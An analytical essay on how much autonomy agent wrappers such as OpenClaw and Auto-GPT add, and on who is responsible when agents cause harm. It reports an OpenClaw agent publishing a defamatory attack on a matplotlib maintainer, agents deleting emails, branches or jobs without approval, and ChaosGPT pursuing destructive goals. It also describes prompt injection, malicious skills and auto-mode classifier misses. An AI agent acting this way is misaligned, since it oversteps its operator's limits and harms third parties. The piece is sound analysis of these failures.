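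None of these experiments included Auto-GPT, OpenClaw or Hermes, so the evidence about hobbyists is indirect. It suggests that a competent amateur can build a wrapper nearly as good as the laboratories' own for software work. The loop at the core of OpenClaw is similar to the plain loop that matched Claude Code in METR's tests. On CORE-Bench, the open-source OpenCode solved three to five fewer tasks out of 39 than the developers' own wrappers, but CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 solved all 39, three more than Claude Code. Hobbyists can also copy Codex, which is open source.

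The laboratories' clearest advantage is that they can train a model and design its wrapper together. Zeng and colleagues' own version of programmatic tool calling raised Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, while Anthropic's version raised it to 49.3%. They suspect that Anthropic's version is closer to what Claude used in training. Anthropic offers the feature to outside programmers, so hobbyists can benefit from this advantage even though they can't reproduce it.

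Hobbyists can also ask a model to improve the wrapper. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read the records of an agent's successes and failures, then rewrite the instructions, tools and memory of the agent, which ran on a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini. One problem was that agents saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding a check for this was enough to raise the success rate by more than 2%. Across 13 sets of tasks, the rewritten agents averaged 66%, compared with about 60% for three methods designed by people. Those methods were general ways of prompting a model, not carefully built wrappers, so they are a fairly weak baseline. When GPT-5 mini did the rewriting instead of Opus, the resulting agents failed to beat the human-designed methods in most fields.

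An amateur's wrapper may be further behind on cost than on ability. Vats and Golev compared three open-source wrappers, and an operator who chose the wrong one could pay for 40 times as many tokens for the same task.

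## How much autonomy a wrapper adds

A language model on its own has almost no autonomy. A wrapper can add a great deal, often through a single setting, without making the model any better at its work. Four things show how much autonomy an agent has:

- how long it runs unattended
- what it may touch, including files, programs, accounts and money
- who starts its actions, which could be a person, a timer or the agent itself
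- whether it can rewrite its own instructions

None of these depends on how often the agent succeeds, so somebody could work out all four without ever giving the agent a task.

### Three test cases

An agent can have high ability but low autonomy. Claude Code with a leading model can write a working program, but if its approval prompts are on and the user is away, it waits for approval.

The opposite case is a weak model with full control of a computer. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a blog post whose author ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters). The agent could run shell commands and could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, although it refused one request to create a file there. The evidence is thin because the summary is machine-written and names two different Qwen models. But the result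 is what OpenClaw's documentation would lead you to expect, and deleting a folder of photographs doesn't require a capable model.

The last case is a script, with no model, that runs every night and deletes every file more than thirty days old. It may run for years without anyone looking at it, it can delete anything its owner can, and a clock starts it. It scores high on three of the four measures, but few people worry about such scripts, because the author knows exactly what they will do. An agent with the same permissions chooses its commands after reading whatever input it receives, so nobody can list them in advance. Autonomy alone therefore doesn't measure danger, which also depends on whether anyone can predict what the program will do.

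### Levels, code and usage data

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They argue that this is a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's ability. They name their five levels after the user's role. (Their "operator" directs all the work, a narrower meaning than the usual one of someone who runs an agent.) To illustrate the levels, they imagine a user asking about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and tools the same across levels.

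| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views; the user can request changes but may not be able to take over |
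| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a login or wants sign-off on an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), other researchers' scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five levels of this scale. It traces the general idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

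Feng and colleagues also propose a way to test an agent's level. The agent first attempts tasks alone and counts as Level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise a person gives it approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

This test brings ability back into the measurement of autonomy. An agent that needs approval for every command would get stuck when run alone but succeed once somebody approved its commands. It would be rated Level 4, even though it can't do anything by itself. An incompetent agent with full control of a computer would fail alone and be rated lower, even though nobody has to approve what it does. The levels seem more useful for describing an agent's design than for testing it.

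They also leave out what an agent is allowed to use, which Feng and colleagues treat separately as "agency". In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it does sums all day without supervision. The distinction is reasonable, but somebody has to measure both for safety purposes.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher by reading the wrapper's code without running the agent. Two concern the agent's impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: whether the interactions between agents have a fixed order or limit, how often the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

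A few settings determine much of the autonomy a wrapper adds. AutoGen, an open-source framework, has a human-input setting with three values. "Always" makes the agent ask after every step, "terminate" makes it ask only about stopping, and "never" means it doesn't ask. Other settings control whether the agent can run code and whether that code runs in a container, which keeps it from changing the rest of the computer.

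Three researchers scored ten programs built on AutoGen. Eight got the highest score for actions because they could run arbitrary code, seven got it for their environment, and seven got it for never consulting a person. The raters' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so the raters achieved 64% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. For actions, kappa was only 0.30, partly because programmers can add tools that AutoGen's own settings don't show. The approval attribute was hard to interpret too. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every click.

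They also found that programmers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, though one program, Composio, consistently switched off the container. This matters for OpenClaw because its operators can change its settings without editing its code. Two people can therefore run identical code with very different amounts of autonomy, and someone reading that code would see only the defaults.

Usage data can show how much autonomy people allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

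The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rise came partly from growing trust and more ambitious tasks, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The pattern supports the distinction between autonomy and ability, although the number of users was also growing quickly and new users may behave differently. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

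Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its API. By Claude's estimate, 73% came from agents with a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. One group of calls, routine system checks during heartbeats like OpenClaw's, scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk.

This sample shows how long Claude Code runs but not how long hobbyists' home-made agents do, because Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions. Turn length would also be a misleading measure of OpenClaw's autonomy. An agent that runs for one minute 48 times a day has very short turns, even if its operator hasn't looked at it for a month.

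### Auto-GPT and OpenClaw on the four measures

| | Auto-GPT with approval | Auto-GPT in continuous mode | OpenClaw with default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it runs unattended | One step, or as many as the operator approves in advance | Until it finishes, reaches an optional step limit or the operator presses Ctrl+C | Indefinitely, while the computer is on |
| What it may touch | The web, and files in its own workspace folder | The same | Whatever its account on the computer can reach, plus any services the operator connects |
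| Who starts its actions | The operator starts the run and approves each step | The operator starts the run, then the agent continues alone | The operator, by sending a message, or a timer every 30 minutes |
| Whether it can rewrite its instructions | No; the operator sets its role and limits | No | Yes; it can edit the file that describes its character and rules |

Only the first and third rows differ between the two versions of Auto-GPT. The model, tools and code are the same, and the operator switches between the versions by adding or omitting "--continuous" in the command that starts the program. The user guide puts a skull next to this option, describes it as "NOT recommended", and warns that the agent may run forever or do things its operator would not usually authorise.

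OpenClaw works roughly that way by default. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes two sets of rules that can block commands or require approval, one in OpenClaw's settings and one on the machine that runs the command. Both are fully permissive unless the operator tightens them, a default the documentation calls "YOLO mode". OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* adds that sandboxing is off by default because the program is meant to be a personal assistant for "one trusted operator".

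That reasoning explains why OpenClaw trusts the operator, but the agent also reads emails and web pages that other people wrote. OpenAI made different choices for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off, typically can't reach beyond the current project folder, and must follow rules about when to stop and ask.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the heartbeat, the timer in early versions, is now an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". Setup creates the job once, and if the operator deletes it, it stays deleted.

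An OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own instructions because they are stored in a few text files. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, the agent reads its personality, its notes about the user and its memory from these files at the start of every session, and the operator can ask it to edit them. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for the personality file, ends by describing the file as "yours to evolve". It includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, but nothing in the template enforces this.

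The same file encourages the agent to work things out before asking, and to "come back with answers, not questions". It also tells the agent to check before taking any public action that nobody requested. These instructions influence the model, whereas an approval prompt in the code stops the command until somebody answers. The agent can change its instructions by editing the file that the next session will read. This doesn't retrain the model, so an operator can undo the change by restoring the old file.

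### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, holds the agent's logins and connects it to chat services. By default it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so if strangers can reach an installation, its operator has usually changed a setting or routed outside traffic to it. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 publicly reachable installations on 31 January 2026 by searching for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Bitsight, a security ratings company, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.

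These counts are compatible, since Censys counted what was visible at one time and Bitsight counted everything that appeared over nearly two weeks. A control page that anyone can find may still require a password, so neither count measures break-ins. Until a fix at the end of January, an attacker could take over even an agent kept off the open internet if its operator clicked on a malicious link.

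Attackers also got in through skills, the add-ons that give an agent new functions. Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory, and reported on 1 February 2026 that 341 of them (12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, so the high percentage mostly reflects one attacker. The percentage is also weak evidence of how many people installed the skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new set in June, including two that installed programs for stealing passwords and other data from Macs.

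Prompt injection does not require an add-on. An attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent treats them as if they came from its operator. The wrapper's loop makes this possible by adding everything the agent reads to the same text as the operator's request. Willison has warned of a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent can read private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out. An OpenClaw agent with access to its operator's email has all three.

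Some of the worst accidents involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, so the agent had to shorten its history to make room. By Yue's account, the shortened version left out the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

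Yue's approval rule was only a sentence in the text the model was reading. If the wrapper's code had required approval for each deletion, shortening the history would not have removed the requirement.

Anthropic's engineers have had similar trouble with Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal Anthropic log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared copy of a project's code. In another, an agent told to cancel a job picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. We can't calculate a failure rate from these examples because they don't include the number of sessions that went well.

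ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises OpenClaw's own report of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and OpenClaw fixed all those it could act on. In one recurring kind of bug, limits on an agent's permissions got lost when a request passed through several steps. Another lesson was that withdrawing a permission should also affect tasks already running.

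An audit of this kind finds places where the program doesn't follow its own rules, but it doesn't make those rules stricter. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and stored passwords and keys unencrypted.

### Moltbook

Moltbook was a social network for agents, mostly OpenClaw agents, and people were only supposed to watch. Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to be founding religions and complaining about humans. Schlicht said AI had written all of the site's code.

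On 2 February the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. Its researchers had found a key in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser, and nobody had switched on the rules that should have limited what the key could do. They could read roughly 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, and they could also change posts. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of hearing about it.

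The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post directly with a simple program. So the 1.5 million figure was poor evidence of how many agents existed, and readers could not assume that an agent had written a given post.

Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to estimate how much people were involved from the timing of accounts' posts. An agent that acts only on its timer should post at regular intervals, while one that also posts when its owner tells it to should post irregularly. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. If the gaps average four hours, a standard deviation of one hour gives a coefficient of 0.25, and a standard deviation of six hours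 gives 1.5.

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the active accounts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group, and the rest in between. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

The method can't show who wrote a particular post. A person might tell an agent to post and leave the words to the model, or an agent might post irregularly because its computer was sometimes off. A person can write a script that posts exactly every four hours. But Li's results and the ownership figures together make it likely that people prompted or wrote a large share of the posts that looked spontaneous.

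Even the regular accounts didn't act entirely on their own initiative. Their owners had signed them up, and a timer in the wrapper triggered them. They were autonomous in the same sense as the nightly script, except that a model chose the words.

Moltbook also exposed agents to prompt injection, since its purpose was for them to read text from strangers. Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway examined 19,802 posts from the first few days and found 506, or 2.6%, that contained hidden instructions aimed at other agents. Nobody knows how many of these attempts worked.

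### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they give an agent more control. It distinguishes five levels by what the model's output decides. At the lowest level, the program only prints the output. At the next three, the output determines, in turn, which path the program takes, which function it runs and with what inputs, and whether it keeps going. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

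They went through a list of values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how each is affected as the level of autonomy rises. Some benefits grow, including how much an agent can help. But errors also accumulate over more steps, and an agent with access to more services can leak more information. Security gets worse at the highest level, where an agent writes its own code and can do things the developer never thought of. At lower levels, the developer controls which code the agent can use and can block dangerous functions.

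Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues' definition makes it hard to say what they would prohibit. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, states that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation". Yet any agent with a shell can write and run new code, including OpenClaw and even the hundred-line mini-SWE-agent. Mitchell and colleagues specify code "beyond predefined constraints", so they might accept an agent in a good sandbox. In that case, what the agent is allowed to access matters more than whether it writes code.

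The claim that there is no clear benefit seems too strong. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they also point out that people can make the result worse if the material is too complicated for them to follow. Gwern made the same point about chess. An agent that waits until morning for approval is also of little use to somebody who wants an inbox watched overnight.

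A more practical objection is that keeping a person involved may not give that person much control. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that people stop paying close attention after seeing enough of them, which it calls "approval fatigue". If that is right, a prompt before every command mostly adds delay.

The 93% figure alone doesn't prove the habit. Suppose two of every hundred commands are harmful. A user who accepts 93 might have refused both harmful commands and five harmless ones, or seven harmless ones and neither of the harmful ones. You would also expect careful users to accept most commands if the agent is usually right. To measure the habit, somebody would have to slip known bad commands into ordinary sessions and count how many people approve them.

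Research on browser warnings gives some idea of how people will respond to approval prompts. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only 33% of Firefox's. For malware and phishing warnings, the figure was below a quarter in both browsers. Much seems to depend on a warning's design and on how often it is a false alarm. When a wrapper asks for approval before nearly every command, nearly all of its prompts are false alarms.

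The behavior of experienced Claude Code users also fits the idea that people tire of prompts. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

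That is plausible, but it's weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A beginner who refuses a command at the prompt has less need to interrupt, so some of the increase in interruptions comes from the change of setting. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), which suggests that they were mostly trying to get the work done. Interrupting also requires somebody to be watching, as Yue's experience shows, and probably nobody is watching when an agent starts running at three in the morning.

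Unlike permission prompts, false alarms like the one in 1980 were rare, and the people checking them had a second source of information. A Claude Code user may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon and often knows only what the agent has displayed.

In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, another model does most of the approving. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as "clean up the PR", as permission.

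Replacing a person with a classifier hands over still more control on the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use. It also makes the agent more dangerous only if the person would have caught more than 83% of those cases. A careful person might, and Anthropic says that auto mode isn't a substitute for careful review of important systems. Nobody has measured how many a person would catch after they had already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

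## Who takes the deliberate step

Some operators turn approval prompts off, and others never see any because OpenClaw's default settings don't require them. Both end up with an agent that acts unsupervised, but only the first group decided on it. Karnofsky assumed that people turn a tool into an agent deliberately. In the full sense of the word, a deliberate act meets three conditions:

- The person intends to do it.
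- The person knows what it will make possible.
- The person could have done otherwise.

In ethics, individual responsibility often depends on the ability to do otherwise, according to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025). Ordinary people seem to care about knowledge and purpose as well. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people read stories in which a user and an AI together caused a bank theft. They concluded that people judged the main cause to be whichever of the two acted "knowingly, purposefully, and without external constraint".

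A person can meet some of the conditions but not others. Someone who copies an installation command from a tutorial intends to install a program but may not know that the command also turns off approval prompts. An employee who turns them off on a manager's orders intends and understands the change but has little choice.

Someone who could have acted differently may still have been unable to prevent the result. Richards could have kept Auto-GPT to himself, but Nakajima published BabyAGI three days later, and other people gave BabyAGI tools within about two weeks. *Higher-Order Responsibility* uses the term "responsibility gap" for outcomes that break a rule even though no single party could have prevented them.

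### What each party intends and knows

| Party | Act | Intends it | Knows what it enables | Could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains a model to use tools | Yes | In general, but not what a particular agent will do | Yes |
| Wrapper author | Publishes a loop | Yes | Knows the code, but not who will run it or why | Yes, though somebody else may publish a similar one |
| Skill author | Publishes an add-on | Yes | Knows the add-on, but not the agent's other permissions | Yes |
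| Operator | Grants accounts and runs the agent without approval prompts | Usually intends to grant the accounts, but may never have thought about approval | Anything from expert knowledge to none | Yes, and can stop the agent later |

Knowledge varies the most. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how people will use the models. People who adapt a model for a particular job know the job but often have less technical skill. An accident may therefore be foreseeable only to someone with both kinds of knowledge, and there may be no such person.

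Wrapper authors' disclaimers sometimes show that they know the risks. *Auto GPT*, the Auto-GPT project's description, requires users to "assume all risks", including data loss and system failure, and makes them "solely responsible" for acting on the program's output. The disclaimer is meant to pass responsibility to the operator, but it is also good evidence that the authors knew what could go wrong.

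An honest skill author may have much less idea what an agent will do with the skill. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists combinations of tools, such as the browser and the file tool, among the ways to attack an agent. Skills can also combine badly by accident. If an operator installs one author's skill for reading medical records and another's for posting to a public website, the agent could publish medical records, which neither author intended. The people behind the malicious skills in OpenClaw's directory, however, met all three conditions, while the operators who installed those skills didn't know what they were installing.

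Operators may have agreed to terms that make them responsible for everything. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns the user final responsibility for choosing to use an agent, but acknowledges that people often accept such terms "with only half a thought". Accepting terms this way is poor evidence that an operator understands the risk.

Some programs make it easier to establish that the operator knew the risk. Claude Code's option for turning off approval is "--dangerously-skip-permissions", so anyone who types it has had some warning, as has anyone who ignores the skull in AutoGPT's user guide. An OpenClaw operator who keeps the defaults doesn't have to type an option like Claude Code's.

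### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, turned it down. As Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the project requires a human to be involved in any new code, and he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken him to write it. (The maintainers later decided that it was too fragile to be worth having from anyone.)

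The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". In his first post about it, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh writes that the agent went through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology, then continued offering code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article and not to his account.

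Six days after the article appeared, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to schedule its own checks for new work. They had also told it to blog often, so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By their own account, they sent replies of five to ten words and supervised very little.

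If that is true, the operator met all three conditions for making an agent that publishes without review. They wanted it to work alone, gave it the accounts it needed, and told it to stop asking. They did not meet the conditions for the article itself, which they say they neither ordered nor read in advance. Their statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but these come between two denials, so a "not" is probably missing.

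The agent's instruction file makes the article less surprising. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. Its "only real rule" was "Don't be an asshole", followed by a ban on leaking private information. OpenClaw's current template has a line about checking before public actions. The agent's file lacked that line, either because somebody removed it or the template didn't have it at the time.

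It is unclear who wrote the combative lines, because the agent could edit the file. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed, and guessed that the file had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook. Either the operator wrote those lines and had good reason to expect a fight, or the agent added them and the operator had failed to read a file that they knew shaped its behaviour. Shambaugh had asked for a dated history of the file, which would show who added the lines, but the operator shared only one version.

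OpenClaw's maintainers also had a part in this. They intended agents to edit their own instructions and could have locked the file. Nothing suggests that they intended anything like the article. It is harder to tell whether they foresaw that an agent might make itself more aggressive by editing its instructions.

The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Those companies had chosen to sell models that can use tools, but the operator made it difficult for any of them to know about this agent. The AI Incident Database lists the underlying model as unknown. Researchers could test whether the article was a rare result or a likely one by running the same instructions and rejection through several models many times, but without the model's name and the full session history, the test would be only approximate.

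The operator has the weakest excuse for what happened after publication. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it "you should act more professional" and left it running. By then the operator knew what it could do and could have stopped it by switching off its virtual machine. They did not explain why they waited. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

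The agent had posted its own comment on who was responsible. It noted that a boss can dismiss an employee, but wrongly claimed that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. An operator can also shut an agent down. Shambaugh asked this operator to do so, and the agent's account soon went quiet.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave each a probability. He divided the first into two versions without giving separate odds for them.

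| Explanation | Odds | Operator intended the article | Operator had reason to expect it | Operator could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, following a combative file that the operator wrote | 75% for this and the next row together | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent acted alone after making its own file more combative | See above | No | Less clearly | Yes |
| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
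| A human wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shambaugh's estimates imply a one in four chance that a person intended the article, but the operator could have prevented it in every case. These are personal judgments, and he was the article's target, though he did list evidence against his preferred explanation.

The best evidence that an agent was at work is its GitHub activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the article eight hours into that period. The operator's statement also differs in style from the agent's posts. The statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the posts have straight apostrophes and many of the habits of AI-written text.

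This evidence doesn't rule out that the operator asked for the article. An agent would be active for 59 hours whether or not somebody sent it one extra message. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says that somebody could have been steering the agent part of the time but clearly not all of it. Willison, in *12th February 2026* (2026), thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such an article unprompted, but that it would be trivial to prompt one to do so. Profit is another possible motive, since somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists unconnected to the agent.

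The operator's messages to the agent would settle the matter if they were genuine and complete. The model providers may also have some or all of them on record. The operator posted their statement on the agent's blog, which shows that they controlled the blog but not that the statement is true.

Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little, because harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. That is reasonable from the victim's point of view, but the explanation matters more for prevention. The threat of punishment might deter an operator who is thinking of ordering an attack, but it would do less to deter one who never imagined that a bug-fixing agent would attack anyone.

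### A destructive goal and a careless installation

ChaosGPT was the opposite case, in which the operator set a terrible goal and the agent had almost no effect. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes a user giving Auto-GPT goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, and planned to tweet about it. It started a second agent to help with the research. When the second agent replied that it was focused on peace, the first tried to change its mind and failed. The first agent posted two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

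This operator clearly took the step on purpose. The video in Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) shows that continuous mode was on and that its warning appeared on the screen. It is less clear that the operator wanted the agent to destroy humanity. Someone who expected a program built on GPT-3.5 (the model it used, according to The Decoder) to do that would probably not have posted the video on YouTube for entertainment. The operator chose to run the agent but probably knew that it would achieve very little.

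MJ Rathbun's operator had a harmless goal, but the agent was far more capable than ChaosGPT and hurt a real person. An operator's intentions are therefore a poor guide to the damage an agent does, at least when agents differ this much in ability. A capable agent with ChaosGPT's goals would be much more worrying than either.

Other users have no particular intention about autonomy. Suppose a retired teacher in the Shenzhen queue wants an assistant to help with email, and an engineer installs OpenClaw on her laptop with its default settings. She doesn't know that it can run any command her account allows, or that a timer will start it while she is asleep. She could have refused, but she didn't understand what she was agreeing to. The engineer knows more about the software but doesn't know what is in her inbox.

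By evening she has an autonomous agent, although nobody decided that she in particular should have one. The developer, the maintainers and the engineer each acted deliberately, but for customers in general. Appealing to her conscience would be useless, because she doesn't think she has done anything that raises a moral question, but a clear question during installation might work.

### Operator, author or developer

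The argument for holding the operator responsible is that models and wrappers have no particular purpose until an operator gives them one. The same OpenClaw code that ran MJ Rathbun sorts other people's email. The operator is also usually the person best placed to stop the agent.

People other than the operator can also set an agent's goals. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. Even when the operator sets the goal, the agent may choose a means the operator would have rejected.

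People's intuitions follow this distinction. In one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, a user told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. In another, the user told the AI only to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. An operator who gives a vague goal may therefore attract less blame than one who gives precise orders, which is a bad incentive if vague goals are riskier.

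The case for the wrapper author rests on default settings. Many people never change them, as Cihon and colleagues found with AutoGen. If 90,000 of 100,000 operators keep a default, the wrapper author can change 90,000 agents by editing one line of code, while persuading one operator changes only one agent. Authors also know what the settings do, and a new user may not.

Defaults have less effect on people who know what they want. Auto-GPT asked for approval by default, but ChaosGPT's operator bypassed this with one option. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask, so they would probably have done the same. A wrapper's author can protect the retired teacher far more easily than they can stop either of those operators. The author's control is also limited because anyone can copy free software and change the defaults back.

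Model developers are now arguably the ones who take the deliberate step, because they train models to use tools, run them as agents in tests, and sell them for that purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers can't be responsible for what an autonomous agent does because they can't predict or fully control it. That seems to require too much knowledge. A developer can know that some actions will go too far without knowing which ones. Anthropic, for example, measured how often the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed such actions, so it knows that some will get through.

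Selling an agent despite such risks may be reasonable, since the product is useful and a perfect one doesn't exist. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using auto mode in isolated environments and warns that it may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. This advice and warning are signs of a considered decision, which is what "deliberate" normally means. The developer still doesn't choose each customer's goal, so it shares responsibility for a particular accident with whoever did.

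### Many hands

Another possible answer is that nobody in particular takes the step. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party involved can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

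Shavit and colleagues also name a "system deployer", who builds the system around the model and operates it. With a free wrapper, that role is often split between the author, who builds the system, and the operator, who runs it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds the makers of outside tools that agents depend on, who may be neither model developers nor providers of the agent.

Describing an AI as separate parts can also make people blame the human less. Carro and Lagnado repeated the story in which the user asks only for money, but split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Participants gave the tool 79 and the language model 70. They were rating software in a made-up story, not the people who wrote it, so the result is weak evidence of how they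 would judge a wrapper author. It does suggest that people blame the operator less when the chain between the operator and the harm is longer.

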